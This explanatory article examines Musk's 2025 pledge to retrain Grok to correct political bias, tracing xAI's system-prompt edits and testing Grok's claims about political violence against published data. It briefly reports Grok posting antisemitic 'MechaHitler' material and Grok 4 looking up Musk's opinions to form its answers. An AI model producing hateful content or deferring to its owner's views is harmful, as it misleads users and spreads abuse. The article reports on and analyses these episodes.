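# Announced retraining of chatbots to correct political bias: Grok and how such changes can be checked

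## What Musk announced for Grok and which parts of a chatbot can be changed

Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company became SpaceXAI in 2026 and now trades as SpaceXSI. People use Grok through its own website and apps and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it under a post and get a public reply. Musk has presented it from the start as a "truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he regards as "woke", and has complained for about as long that its answers lean left. In June 2025 he announced that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the rewritten version.

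Checking whether xAI kept that promise is difficult because changes to different parts of a chatbot can produce the same visible shift in its political answers. Those answers depend on the numbers set inside the model during training, on written instructions that staff can edit in minutes, and on any web pages the chatbot looks up while answering. Some changes leave traces that the public can inspect and others leave almost none, so it helps to establish early which part an announcement concerns.

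### The posts of June 2025

The announcement grew out of an argument on X. On Tuesday 17 June 2025, a pseudonymous political account wrote that support for the "violent Democrat Party" had collapsed, and another user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reproduces Grok's reply, which described right-wing violence as more frequent and as causing more deaths, with the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples. The reply also described left-wing violence as rising and included the caveat that biased reporting and differing definitions made exact attribution contentious.

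Musk answered, "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He blamed the answer on Grok's sources, accusing it of "parroting legacy media," and added that he was working on it. Another user then asked whether Grok agreed with Musk. Grok's new reply maintained the earlier answer and gave counts of 267 incidents and 91 deaths on the right and 66 incidents and 19 deaths on the left, attributed to a study in the journal PNAS and to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Whether those figures are accurate is a separate question.

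He did so again on the night of Friday 20 June. Grok had described catturd2, the X account of a conservative personality named Phillip Buchanan, in unflattering terms, and had cited Rolling Stone and Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog that Musk was suing. "Your sourcing is terrible," Musk told the chatbot, in the wording that Al-Sibai, in *You Are Being Updated This Week*, gives, and then: "You are being updated this week." The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok after chatbot uses Media Matters* turned this into a pledge of "immediate retraining". Musk's word was "updated", which covers an edit to the instructions as easily as a new round of training. (The Post Millennial gives only the weekday. Al-Sibai's report on the rebuke places the political-violence exchange in the week before, which points to 20 June and not to the following Friday.)

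Musk made the larger promise within a day. He wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, a version then in preparation that he was thinking of renaming Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and removing mistakes, and would then "retrain on that". His reason was that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". A foundation model is the large general model that a company builds first and then shapes into products. Axios dates the post to Saturday, 21 June. *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, a CNN report by Gold, puts it within three days of the argument about violence. Both accounts are consistent with a post made in the night between Friday and Saturday, shortly after the rebuke.

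Several hours later, according to the newsletter Musk Watch, Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for use in training, which he defined as statements that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* noted that the replies included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories. On a Friday that must be 27 June, since the name was still undecided on the 21st, Musk announced that the new model would be called Grok 4 and would be released just after 4 July. An unnamed source in Gold's report said that Musk's advisers had told him Grok "can't just be molded" to his own point of view and that he understood this, which seems at odds with these announcements.

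In his posts, Musk first complained about the sources Grok cites and then proposed replacing the data it learns from, which is a different part of the system.

### Where a political answer comes from

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text in front of it, picks one and repeats. When Grok answers a question, the text in front of the model holds more than the question. xAI's servers place a set of instructions ahead of it and may insert search results as well. The probability of a particular answer therefore has this form:

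*P*(answer | system prompt, retrieved text, question; weights)

The items between the bar and the semicolon are ordinary text that can differ between conversations and that anyone with access to it could read. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text, and they stay the same for every user until the company installs new ones. Nobody can identify a political opinion by reading the weights directly. Training sets them in two main stages, so a developer can change four things: the text used in the first stage, the methods used in the second, the instructions, and the search results.

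In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large collection of text, the corpus, and predicts each next piece. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the correct piece would have scored slightly higher. Claims that are repeated often in the corpus and presented as settled become the likely way to continue a sentence on a subject such as immigration or taxes, without anyone writing in a position. Musk has usually attributed Grok's politics to this training text. In December 2023, soon after Grok's first release, he wrote that the internet on which it is trained "is overrun with woke nonsense" and that "Grok will get better".

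In December 2024, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave a narrower explanation than Musk's, Musk Watch reports. He said the "primary reason" for Grok's biased answers was text written by ChatGPT that had ended up in the training data, and he described filtering it out as "a struggle". He published nothing that would let outsiders test this claim. In 2026 Musk acknowledged that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained Grok on their outputs, which would deliberately add the same kind of text.

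Changing the corpus is the slowest and most expensive of the interventions. A pretraining run for a model of Grok's class typically takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and xAI trained Grok 3 from scratch on a purpose-built supercomputer that cost more than a billion dollars, according to *MechaHitler*, a documentary video by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining from scratch to remove what Musk dislikes would take a lot of time and money. He also expected it to make the model worse, "because it would be removing a lot of data and adding in a bias". Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios the approach was "fairly expensive" but thought xAI might try it. Only the developer sees the corpus. Even when xAI published the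 design and weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, it did not release the training text.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions consistently. Developers usually start with fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a smaller set of example answers that people have written or chosen. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human raters or a second model (the reward model) score them, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Politics can enter through the choice of examples and the scoring rules.

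An internal xAI guide, which Business Insider described in February 2025, shows how specific those rules can be. The guide was for "tutors", the staff who write and rate answers for Grok. It described some sample replies as "a shining example of what Grok should be" and marked others as breaches of the company's principles. The guide gave "a hard yes" as the right answer to any question about whether racism can affect white people, and classed a reply about the effects of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. For a question on the "border crisis" in the United States, it called for extra context about public criticism of the government's efforts. Musk Watch adds that the guide told tutors to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Users and the model never see such a guide, which affects the model through thousands of individual ratings that each change its weights slightly.

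Post-training costs much less than a new pretraining run and takes days or weeks, though it needs people. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the company's human data team included hundreds of subject experts by June 2026. When the foundation model V9 finished training that year, Musk posted that fine-tuning was already under way and that reinforcement learning would begin "in a few days"; the post is preserved in Backlist's *Grok foundation model V9-Medium (1.5T) has finished training*. The next and larger run was due to end in the week of 22 July 2026, and observers expected it to produce Grok 4.6, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026). Grok 4.6 was released on 12 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).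 If the observers were right and the run ended on schedule, the release came about three weeks after the main training ended.

The "divisive facts" would be most useful in post-training, if they are useful at all. Many thousands of one-line replies would have almost no effect in a pretraining corpus of trillions of words, but a fine-tuning set of that size could noticeably change a model. It is not known whether xAI used them. Some people suspected that it had when Grok began posting extremist material in July, and Read reports the idea as speculation in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*

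News coverage often fails to distinguish training from instructions. Gold's report, for example, groups prompts with adjustments to "weights within the model's code" as the quick alternative to starting over. Both are quicker, but changing the weights produces a different model, while editing a prompt leaves the model unchanged. Developers ordinarily change weights by training the model further on chosen examples, not by editing them directly as a programmer would correct code.

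The system prompt is the operator's written instruction to the model, a page or so of plain English that the servers place at the start of each conversation. Post-training has taught the model to follow instructions placed there. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, as saying that editing the prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. An edit takes some of an employee's time and applies to all users of a product at once. A company can also run several products on the same weights with different prompts, so the Grok that replies in public on X may differ from the one in the private app.

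An instruction cannot remove a tendency from the model. In February 2025, Grok named Musk and Donald Trump when users asked who deserved the death penalty, and xAI added an instruction to stop. 80,000 Hours reports that users got it to continue with a little prodding.

Outsiders can see more of this layer than of the other three. In May 2025 xAI began to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found that among the major AI companies it had checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made theirs public. But someone at the company has to copy the text there. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that an instruction xAI blamed for the July posts appeared nowhere in the published history, and he urged xAI to automate the copying. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire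 corpus of human knowledge"* adds that changes on xAI's servers can alter Grok's replies whatever the published prompt contains.

The last part is retrieval. Grok can search the web and X while it works on an answer, and the servers add the results to the model's input. Its answers can therefore change from day to day depending on what people have posted, even when the weights and system prompt stay the same. xAI described two such cases in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 15 July. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the internet, and its search returned a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

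A developer can adjust retrieval within hours or days, without training, by blocking a site, ranking some sources above others or limiting when the model searches. Users see the links attached to an answer but not how sources were ranked or what a filter removed. Musk's outburst over Media Matters and Rolling Stone fits the retrieval layer best because it concerned citations, although a model can also name a publication it remembers from pretraining. The layers overlap in practice. For example, an instruction to distrust certain sources is a prompt edit that affects retrieval.

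In June 2025, Axios reported that researchers thought developers could build their preferences into a chatbot more subtly through training data, human feedback or distillation, and that these methods could have broader effects and be harder to detect. Nearly all the xAI edits that became public over the next month were to the system prompt.

### What xAI changed, and when

The company had used the prompt this way before. In late February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin confirmed it and said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the instruction after users complained. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". That episode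 led xAI to publish the prompt on GitHub.

When Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly and that users should "notice a difference", there was a public record to check. Reports disagree slightly about when the new wording was added. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, says it was added over the holiday weekend, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the date as Monday 7 July. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* says it was in force by Sunday 6 July, which suggests that xAI made the edit on Sunday and most people noticed on Monday. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* quotes the two new lines that drew attention, one about media bias and one about political incorrectness.

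80,000 Hours reports that late on 7 July an engineer accidentally attached an old, shelved set of instructions to the version of Grok that runs on X. On 8 July Grok published a series of antisemitic posts there. Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* quotes a user who said that xAI deleted the line on political incorrectness that day but kept its other recent changes. xAI switched off Grok's text replies that afternoon and restored them around 11 July.

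A few hours after the restoration, Musk announced that xAI would stop trying to fix Grok with a better system prompt. According to 80,000 Hours' paraphrase, he had spent several hours on the prompt and found it too hard to prevent the extremist replies without producing the sort of left-wing chatbot he despises. He may also have blamed the foundation model on that occasion and promised more selective data for the next one, but the 80,000 Hours account does not mention this. He had blamed foundation models in June. On 13 July, xAI added a note to the system prompt about Grok's tendency to look up Musk's opinions. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) quotes the note: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

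Even so, xAI kept editing the prompt. Two days later, another edit restored the permission to be politically incorrect that xAI had withdrawn a week earlier. The Decoder (2025) published the new wording.

The table sets each promise beside the change that is known to have followed it.

| Date | Promise or explanation | Change known to have followed | Layer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Musk promises "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral" after a researcher's test places it on the left | None documented | Not stated; Musk blamed the internet text in the corpus | Musk on X |
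| December 2024 | Babuschkin blames ChatGPT's answers in the training data | Filtering, by his account; results unpublished | Training data | Musk Watch |
| February 2025 | None in advance | Instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation"; xAI removes it after complaints | System prompt, acting on retrieval | Musk Watch; Fortune |
| May 2025 | After the South Africa replies, xAI promises to publish its prompts | Published prompt calls Grok "extremely skeptical" and warns it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | System prompt | The Verge; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
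| 17 to 21 June 2025 | "Working on it"; "You are being updated this week"; the corpus rewrite | None documented before July | Corpus, for the rewrite; otherwise not stated | Gizmodo; Al-Sibai; Axios |
| 4 to 6 July 2025 | Musk: users should "notice a difference" | "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased"; replies should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if "well substantiated" | System prompt | Techdirt; The Decoder |
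| 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. in California | None; xAI later calls it unintended | Old instructions return, among them "You are maximally based and truth-seeking AI" | System prompt, outside the published version | 80,000 Hours; Willison |
| 8 July 2025 | xAI says it is removing inappropriate posts and acting against hate speech | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line and switches off text replies | System prompt | Ars Technica; 80,000 Hours |
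| 11 July 2025 | Musk gives up on the prompt as a cure, on or about this date | Grok is to act more independently and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | System prompt | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| 13 July 2025 | "A fix to the underlying model is in the works" | Note that adopting its developers' public views is not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI"; no announced completion of the model fix | System prompt; weights promised | The Decoder |
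| 15 July 2025 | xAI says it has "tweaked the prompts" to stop Grok from consulting Musk's views | Answers "must stem from your independent analysis"; permission to be "politically incorrect" returns | System prompt | The Decoder; Willison; The Decoder |
| July to September 2026 | Musk promises to add SpaceX engineering data to training | Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7; coding data from Cursor, a programming-tool company, in 4.5 and 4.7 | Training data and weights | IT之家 |

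A later test by The New York Times found that the instructions of 6 and 11 July measurably changed Grok's answers. Their warnings about the media and secondary sources match Musk's June complaints almost phrase for phrase. The instructions have no visible connection with the corpus.

Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July 2025, is very unlikely to be the retrained model, though some readers took it for that. The launch came eighteen days after Musk's June post about the corpus, and 80,000 Hours infers from his messages that the final training run had ended only about a week earlier. That was not realistically enough time to rewrite a corpus and pretrain a large model on it. In the post, Musk also planned to use the model that became Grok 4 to rewrite the corpus, and to train a later model on the corrected text.

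The later releases are therefore the place to look. Before releasing Grok 4.1 in November 2025, the company spent two weeks comparing answers on live traffic and used the feedback to refine the model's behaviour, which is post-training work. Grok 4.20 and 4.3 followed in February and April 2026. More detail is available about the data for Grok 4.5, which followed in July. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported that it was built on the V9 foundation model, which has 1.5 trillion weights, and used added coding data from Cursor. Musk promised that the next training run would include engineering data from SpaceX, except what American arms-export rules restrict. In August he told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. Grok 4.7, released in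 September, again used Cursor's data.

All of that is new material for coding and engineering. In coverage of the releases from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7, neither Musk nor the company is reported as saying that the corrected corpus exists or that any released model was trained on it. The nearest public product is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which opened in October 2025. The company could still have filtered or rewritten part of its training text without announcing it, so the lack of a statement doesn't prove that it dropped the idea. Outsiders can't check, because the company keeps its training text private.

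## Deciding whether there is a bias to correct

Musk's public reasons for replacing Grok's training text mix three complaints. He called Grok's answer on political violence "objectively false," which is a claim of factual error. He also said Grok was "parroting legacy media," which is an objection to its sources. His older complaint that chatbots are "woke" is about the side they take on questions of value that no dataset can settle, such as how many immigrants a country should admit. An answer can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a chatbot may repeat a correct number from a left-wing website, and a model with no detectable politics may get a date wrong.

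### Which test fits which complaint

Testing for a factual error means writing out the claim with its definitions and dates and comparing it with data. The politics of the people who collected the data matter only if they affected the counting. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported on a test of this kind by the evaluation company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the rate was nearly 52%. Such errors need correcting whatever the developer's politics. Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but this figure is less useful because it combines different kinds of failure, so a developer cannot tell from it what to change.

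To check a chatbot for slanted sourcing, a tester has to count the sources it cites and compare them with a standard for what it should cite. Choosing that standard involves political judgment. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, counted 20 "leftist" sources and three right-of-centre ones in answers from five chatbots. It put PBS, Politico and The Washington Post in the same category as the World Socialist Web Site. Someone who regards PBS as neutral would get a different total from the same answers. Even an agreed count could not show that the answers were wrong. To test that, someone would have to block the disputed sources, ask the same questions again, and check whether the new answers were more accurate or only different.

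Questions of value have no answer key, so testers may ask a chatbot to argue for and against the same policy and compare the two essays, or give it a questionnaire that places people on a political scale. With either method, they must first decide what a neutral result would look like, and much of the dispute about chatbot bias is about that decision.

### The answer on political violence

Whether the left or the right has been more violent is mostly a question of fact, but anyone counting must first define "violent", "left" and "right". Grok's first answer said that right-wing violence since 2016 had been more frequent and more deadly, and these two claims need separate checks. It also described left-wing violence as "often targeting property", according to The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts*.

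The counts in Grok's follow-up reply, 267 incidents against 66 and 91 deaths against 19, are real but misdated. The Washington Post analysed CSIS's database of attacks and foiled plots in April 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), which carried the analysis, gives the same four figures for the period since 2015. Woodward (2021), in *Far-right extremism tied to 73 domestic terror plots in 2020, report finds*, repeats the two right-wing figures with the same starting year. So Grok moved the start by a year and presented a count that was more than four years old as current.

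Grok's other source, the PNAS study *A Comparison of Political Violence by Left-wing, Right-wing and Islamist Extremists* (Jasko, LaFree and colleagues, 2022), used two datasets to compare how likely a radical act was to be violent, depending on the ideology behind it. It found that left-wing acts were less likely to be violent, and that in the United States there was no difference between right-wing and Islamist extremists. In an announcement from START, the terrorism research centre he founded, LaFree called right-wing actors "significantly more violent". This describes the share of radical acts that were violent, not how many there were. If one side committed 1,000 radical acts and 10% were violent, it would account for 100 violent acts, while a side with 100 radical acts, 60% of them violent, would account for 60. The study supports Grok's general picture but cannot establish which side's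 violence was more frequent.

After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe published newer counts in CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025). They define terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by nonstate actors who seek political goals through a broad psychological impact. Over the previous decade, they count 112 deaths in right-wing attacks, 82 in jihadist attacks and 13 in left-wing attacks. Left-wing attacks and plots averaged 4 a year from 2016 to 2024, and right-wing ones averaged 20 a year from 2011 to 2024.

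In the first half of 2025 there were five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the first time in more than 30 years that the left had more. The right-wing incident was the killing of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, so the right still caused more deaths in those months.

CSIS has also changed what it counts. Its database held 893 incidents from January 1994 to May 2020, 222 of them left-wing. The version used for the 2025 brief also starts in January 1994 and covers five more years, but it has only 750 incidents, so CSIS must have dropped some cases. CSIS's *The Rising Threat of Anti-Government Domestic Terrorism* had already used a version with 725. CSIS now lists 41 left-wing incidents from 2016 to July 2025, fewer than the 66 that Grok quoted for a shorter period.

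The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts only killings because it says deaths are easier to compare and verify than incidents. Its February 2026 analysis covers 1975 to 2025 and shows how much a single event or starting date can change the result. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, nearly half of all those killed by right-wing attackers in that period. Cato also cites a 2024 report by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, that covers the years from 1990.

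| Count | Period | Right | Left | Right for each one on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, as Grok quoted them | "Since 2016"; actually 2015 to about the end of 2020 | 91 | 19 | 4.8 |
| Deaths, CSIS | Decade to July 2025 | 112 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Attacks and plots, CSIS | 1 January to 4 July 2025 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Deaths, Cato Institute | 1975 to 2025 | 363 | 68 | 5.3 |
| Deaths without Oklahoma City, Cato Institute | 1975 to 2025 | 195 | 68 | 2.9 |
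| Deaths, National Institute of Justice | From 1990 | 520 | 78 | 6.7 |

Conservative critics dispute the coding. Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* (2025) accuses such studies of picking convenient cases, misrepresenting motives and leaving out key events. The objection has some merit for counts of incidents. CSIS treats more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and premises in early 2025 as economic vandalism and leaves them out. It also classes three attacks connected with the war in Gaza as ethnonationalist. Counting all of these as left-wing would raise the left's total for the first half of 2025 from five to more than 28.

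Counting the three Gaza-related attacks as left-wing would hardly change the death toll. One of them killed two Israeli embassy staff, which would raise the left's total for the decade from 13 to 15, compared with 112 for the right. Other critics wanted Cato to include people who died in the 2020 riots. Cato looked at the 19 most prominent of those homicides and found that most of the dead were looters shot by police or property owners, or victims of ordinary crime. Adding all 19 to the left's total would bring it to 87 deaths since 1975, still well below the right's total with or without the Oklahoma City bombing. Four people coded Cato's cases independently and agreed 95.7% of the time.

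The CSIS brief also has critics on the other side. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* objects that the brief plays down a far-right threat that the data consistently show to be greater. Amy Cooter, an extremism researcher, told The Public's Radio that five cases "is a really low case number" from which to infer a trend. The same caution applies to the single right-wing case in those months.

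Musk was wrong to call Grok's claim about deaths "objectively false", because none of these counts attributes more deaths to the left than to the right. Grok's claim about frequency holds for the attacks and plots that CSIS regards as terrorism, but it might fail under a definition that included vandalism and street disorder. Grok's answer had a caveat about this. Musk could fairly have complained that the follow-up used old figures and misdated them. That calls for a correct date, a newer source and perhaps an instruction to search before quoting statistics. Training the model to give the opposite answer would have replaced a mostly correct statement with an error.

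### The case for a correction

Musk picked a poor example, but there is better evidence for the general complaint that chatbots lean left. In June 2026 The Washington Post tested how leading models answer political questions and recorded whether they gave one side's position or both. The Decoder reproduces the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning position in 80% of cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab, gave only the left-leaning position in 50% of cases, although its makers built it as an alternative to the mainstream products. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both positions in 93% of cases and only the left-leaning one in the other 7%.

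Tests with other methods and in other countries gave similar results. Communications of the ACM reported that British and Brazilian researchers found in 2023 that ChatGPT often favoured the Democrats in the United States and Labour in Britain. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave popular models a questionnaire that the Danish news outlet Altinget had written for candidates in the 2022 general election. The models came out in the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had moved noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

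Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted the resulting answers. Because Democrats also perceived the bias, it is harder for a developer to dismiss the complaint as partisan.

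There are also plausible mechanisms. Luca Rettenberger, a researcher in Karlsruhe, told Communications of the ACM that less widespread opinions may be under-represented in training text, so that models rarely meet them. Post-training can then enlarge a small skew. Suppose that two answers to a policy question are equally good, and that human raters prefer the left-leaning one 55% of the time. A standard reward model learns scores whose difference reproduces the raters' odds:

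score gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Reinforcement learning in its usual form then pushes the chatbot towards a point at which the original odds of the two answers have grown by a factor of

e^(score gap / β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from where it started. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 7.4. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would end by giving the left-leaning one 88% of the time. The 55% and the 0.1 are invented for the example, but the amplification is a normal property of the method, and it would work just as well with raters who leaned right. It needs no intention on anyone's part, which is a reason for developers to measure the outcome and not rely on their own good faith.

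### Why a measured lean is not yet an error

The size of a chatbot's political lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the tester asks. Three tests of Grok within six months of 2026 gave different results. In May, Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers tilted mainly to the right. In June, The Washington Post found many left-leaning answers, but on transgender rights Grok gave only the right-leaning position. The Decoder took that exception, which matches Musk's own view, as a sign of deliberate intervention. In October, Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarised a test in which Grok almost always recommended Republicans.

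Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran the October test. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers. Local opinion made only a limited difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

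A forced choice shows which way a model leans but not how strongly. A model that preferred the same party in every race would score close to 100% whether its preference was very slight or extreme. Both models also searched the web. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts or pages from X in 41%, so part of its lean may come from retrieval and not from its weights. OpenAI objected that the test used the API and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is fair for ordinary use, where few people forbid the chatbot to hedge, but it doesn't explain why the forced answers favored one side so heavily.

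The Grok that Musk complained about in 2025 was also a different model from the one Convovo tested. A developer who relied on the older findings to push Grok further right today would be correcting a lean that two of the three 2026 tests did not find.

Ratings of perceived slant measure how an answer seems to readers, and many readers will see a correct answer as partisan when the facts favor one side. Hall's finding is good evidence about tone and trust on contentious topics, but xAI could not have used it to determine whether the answer about political violence was right. A developer who trained a model on such ratings alone would teach it to soften true statements that one side dislikes.

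Balance and accuracy conflict here, because a reply that called the left and the right equally deadly since 2016 would sound fair but be wrong. Gemini's policy of presenting both sides is reasonable for abortion or tax rates, but applying it to a death toll would suggest a doubt that the data do not support. A developer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and label a contested moral view as settled fact in the name of accuracy.

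There is also no natural midpoint. The centre of a questionnaire depends on the parties of one country in one year, and a model that matched the middle of Danish politics would probably look left-wing on an American scale. A developer could instead aim for the average opinion of the public, for equal help to both sides, or for a model that declines to give opinions. Each is a defensible meaning of "neutral", and a model can meet one without meeting the others.

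### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure it

The two companies that published the most detailed definitions of political bias in late 2025 both avoided placing their models on a left-right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises the Political Compass questionnaire and similar tests because their multiple-choice questions cover little of what people ask chatbots. OpenAI instead wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one to an invasion.

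GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, grades the replies. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's political view, amplifying it with charged language, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. Some of what people experience as a left lean may therefore be a tendency to agree with left-wing users.

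The overall score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that flatters both camps equally can get the same score as one that always favours the left, so the score alone can't settle whether Musk's complaint about values is right. The test doesn't cover his complaint about sources, because OpenAI excluded web search. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is small partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

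Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, tests whether a model treats opposing political positions alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two replies together. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Two further measures are how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

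| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the gaps among the top four as too small to matter. Because its own model did the grading, Anthropic repeated part of it with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Agreement between two models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but both could still overlook the same problems. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to GPT-5, which sometimes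 passed a pair of replies even though one of them, while polite and neutral, had not done what the user asked.

Grok, Llama and the Claude models ran with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably change the result. Grok's 96% therefore reflects both its weights and its system prompt, which xAI had been rewriting for months, so the score cannot isolate the effect of training.

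A model can be even-handed in this sense and still lean strongly to one side. It could write equally good essays for both sides but choose the same side every time someone asks which is right. That may be partly why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well on their makers' tests but gave many one-sided answers in The Washington Post's, although the Post also tested later versions. Anthropic kept its definition in 2026. In its update on election safeguards for the midterms, it again promised to use training and the system prompt to give different viewpoints equal "depth, engagement, and analytical rigor."

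Both companies make an exception for settled questions. Anthropic wants several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where more than one legitimate view exists. Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and using a grader to apply that decision thousands of times doesn't make it neutral.

### Stating the target before training

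In posts in June 2025, Musk blamed "uncorrected data" but did not describe the answers a corrected model should give. Without that description, a developer can present almost any later change as a success. A usable description takes a few pages, and the developer has to write it before training starts.

1. Collect the answers that caused the complaint, with the date, the product, the version and any web pages the model consulted. Mark each as an error, a sourcing problem or a lean on values. Some will need two marks.
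2. For each error, write the correct answer with its definition, period and source. For political violence that might be deaths in attacks that meet CSIS's definition, from 1 January 2016 to the latest available date. Ask someone who dislikes the answer which count they would accept instead.
3. For sourcing, list the outlets the model should trust less, give the reason, and say which errors this ought to remove. If it removes none, the change only replaces one slant with another.
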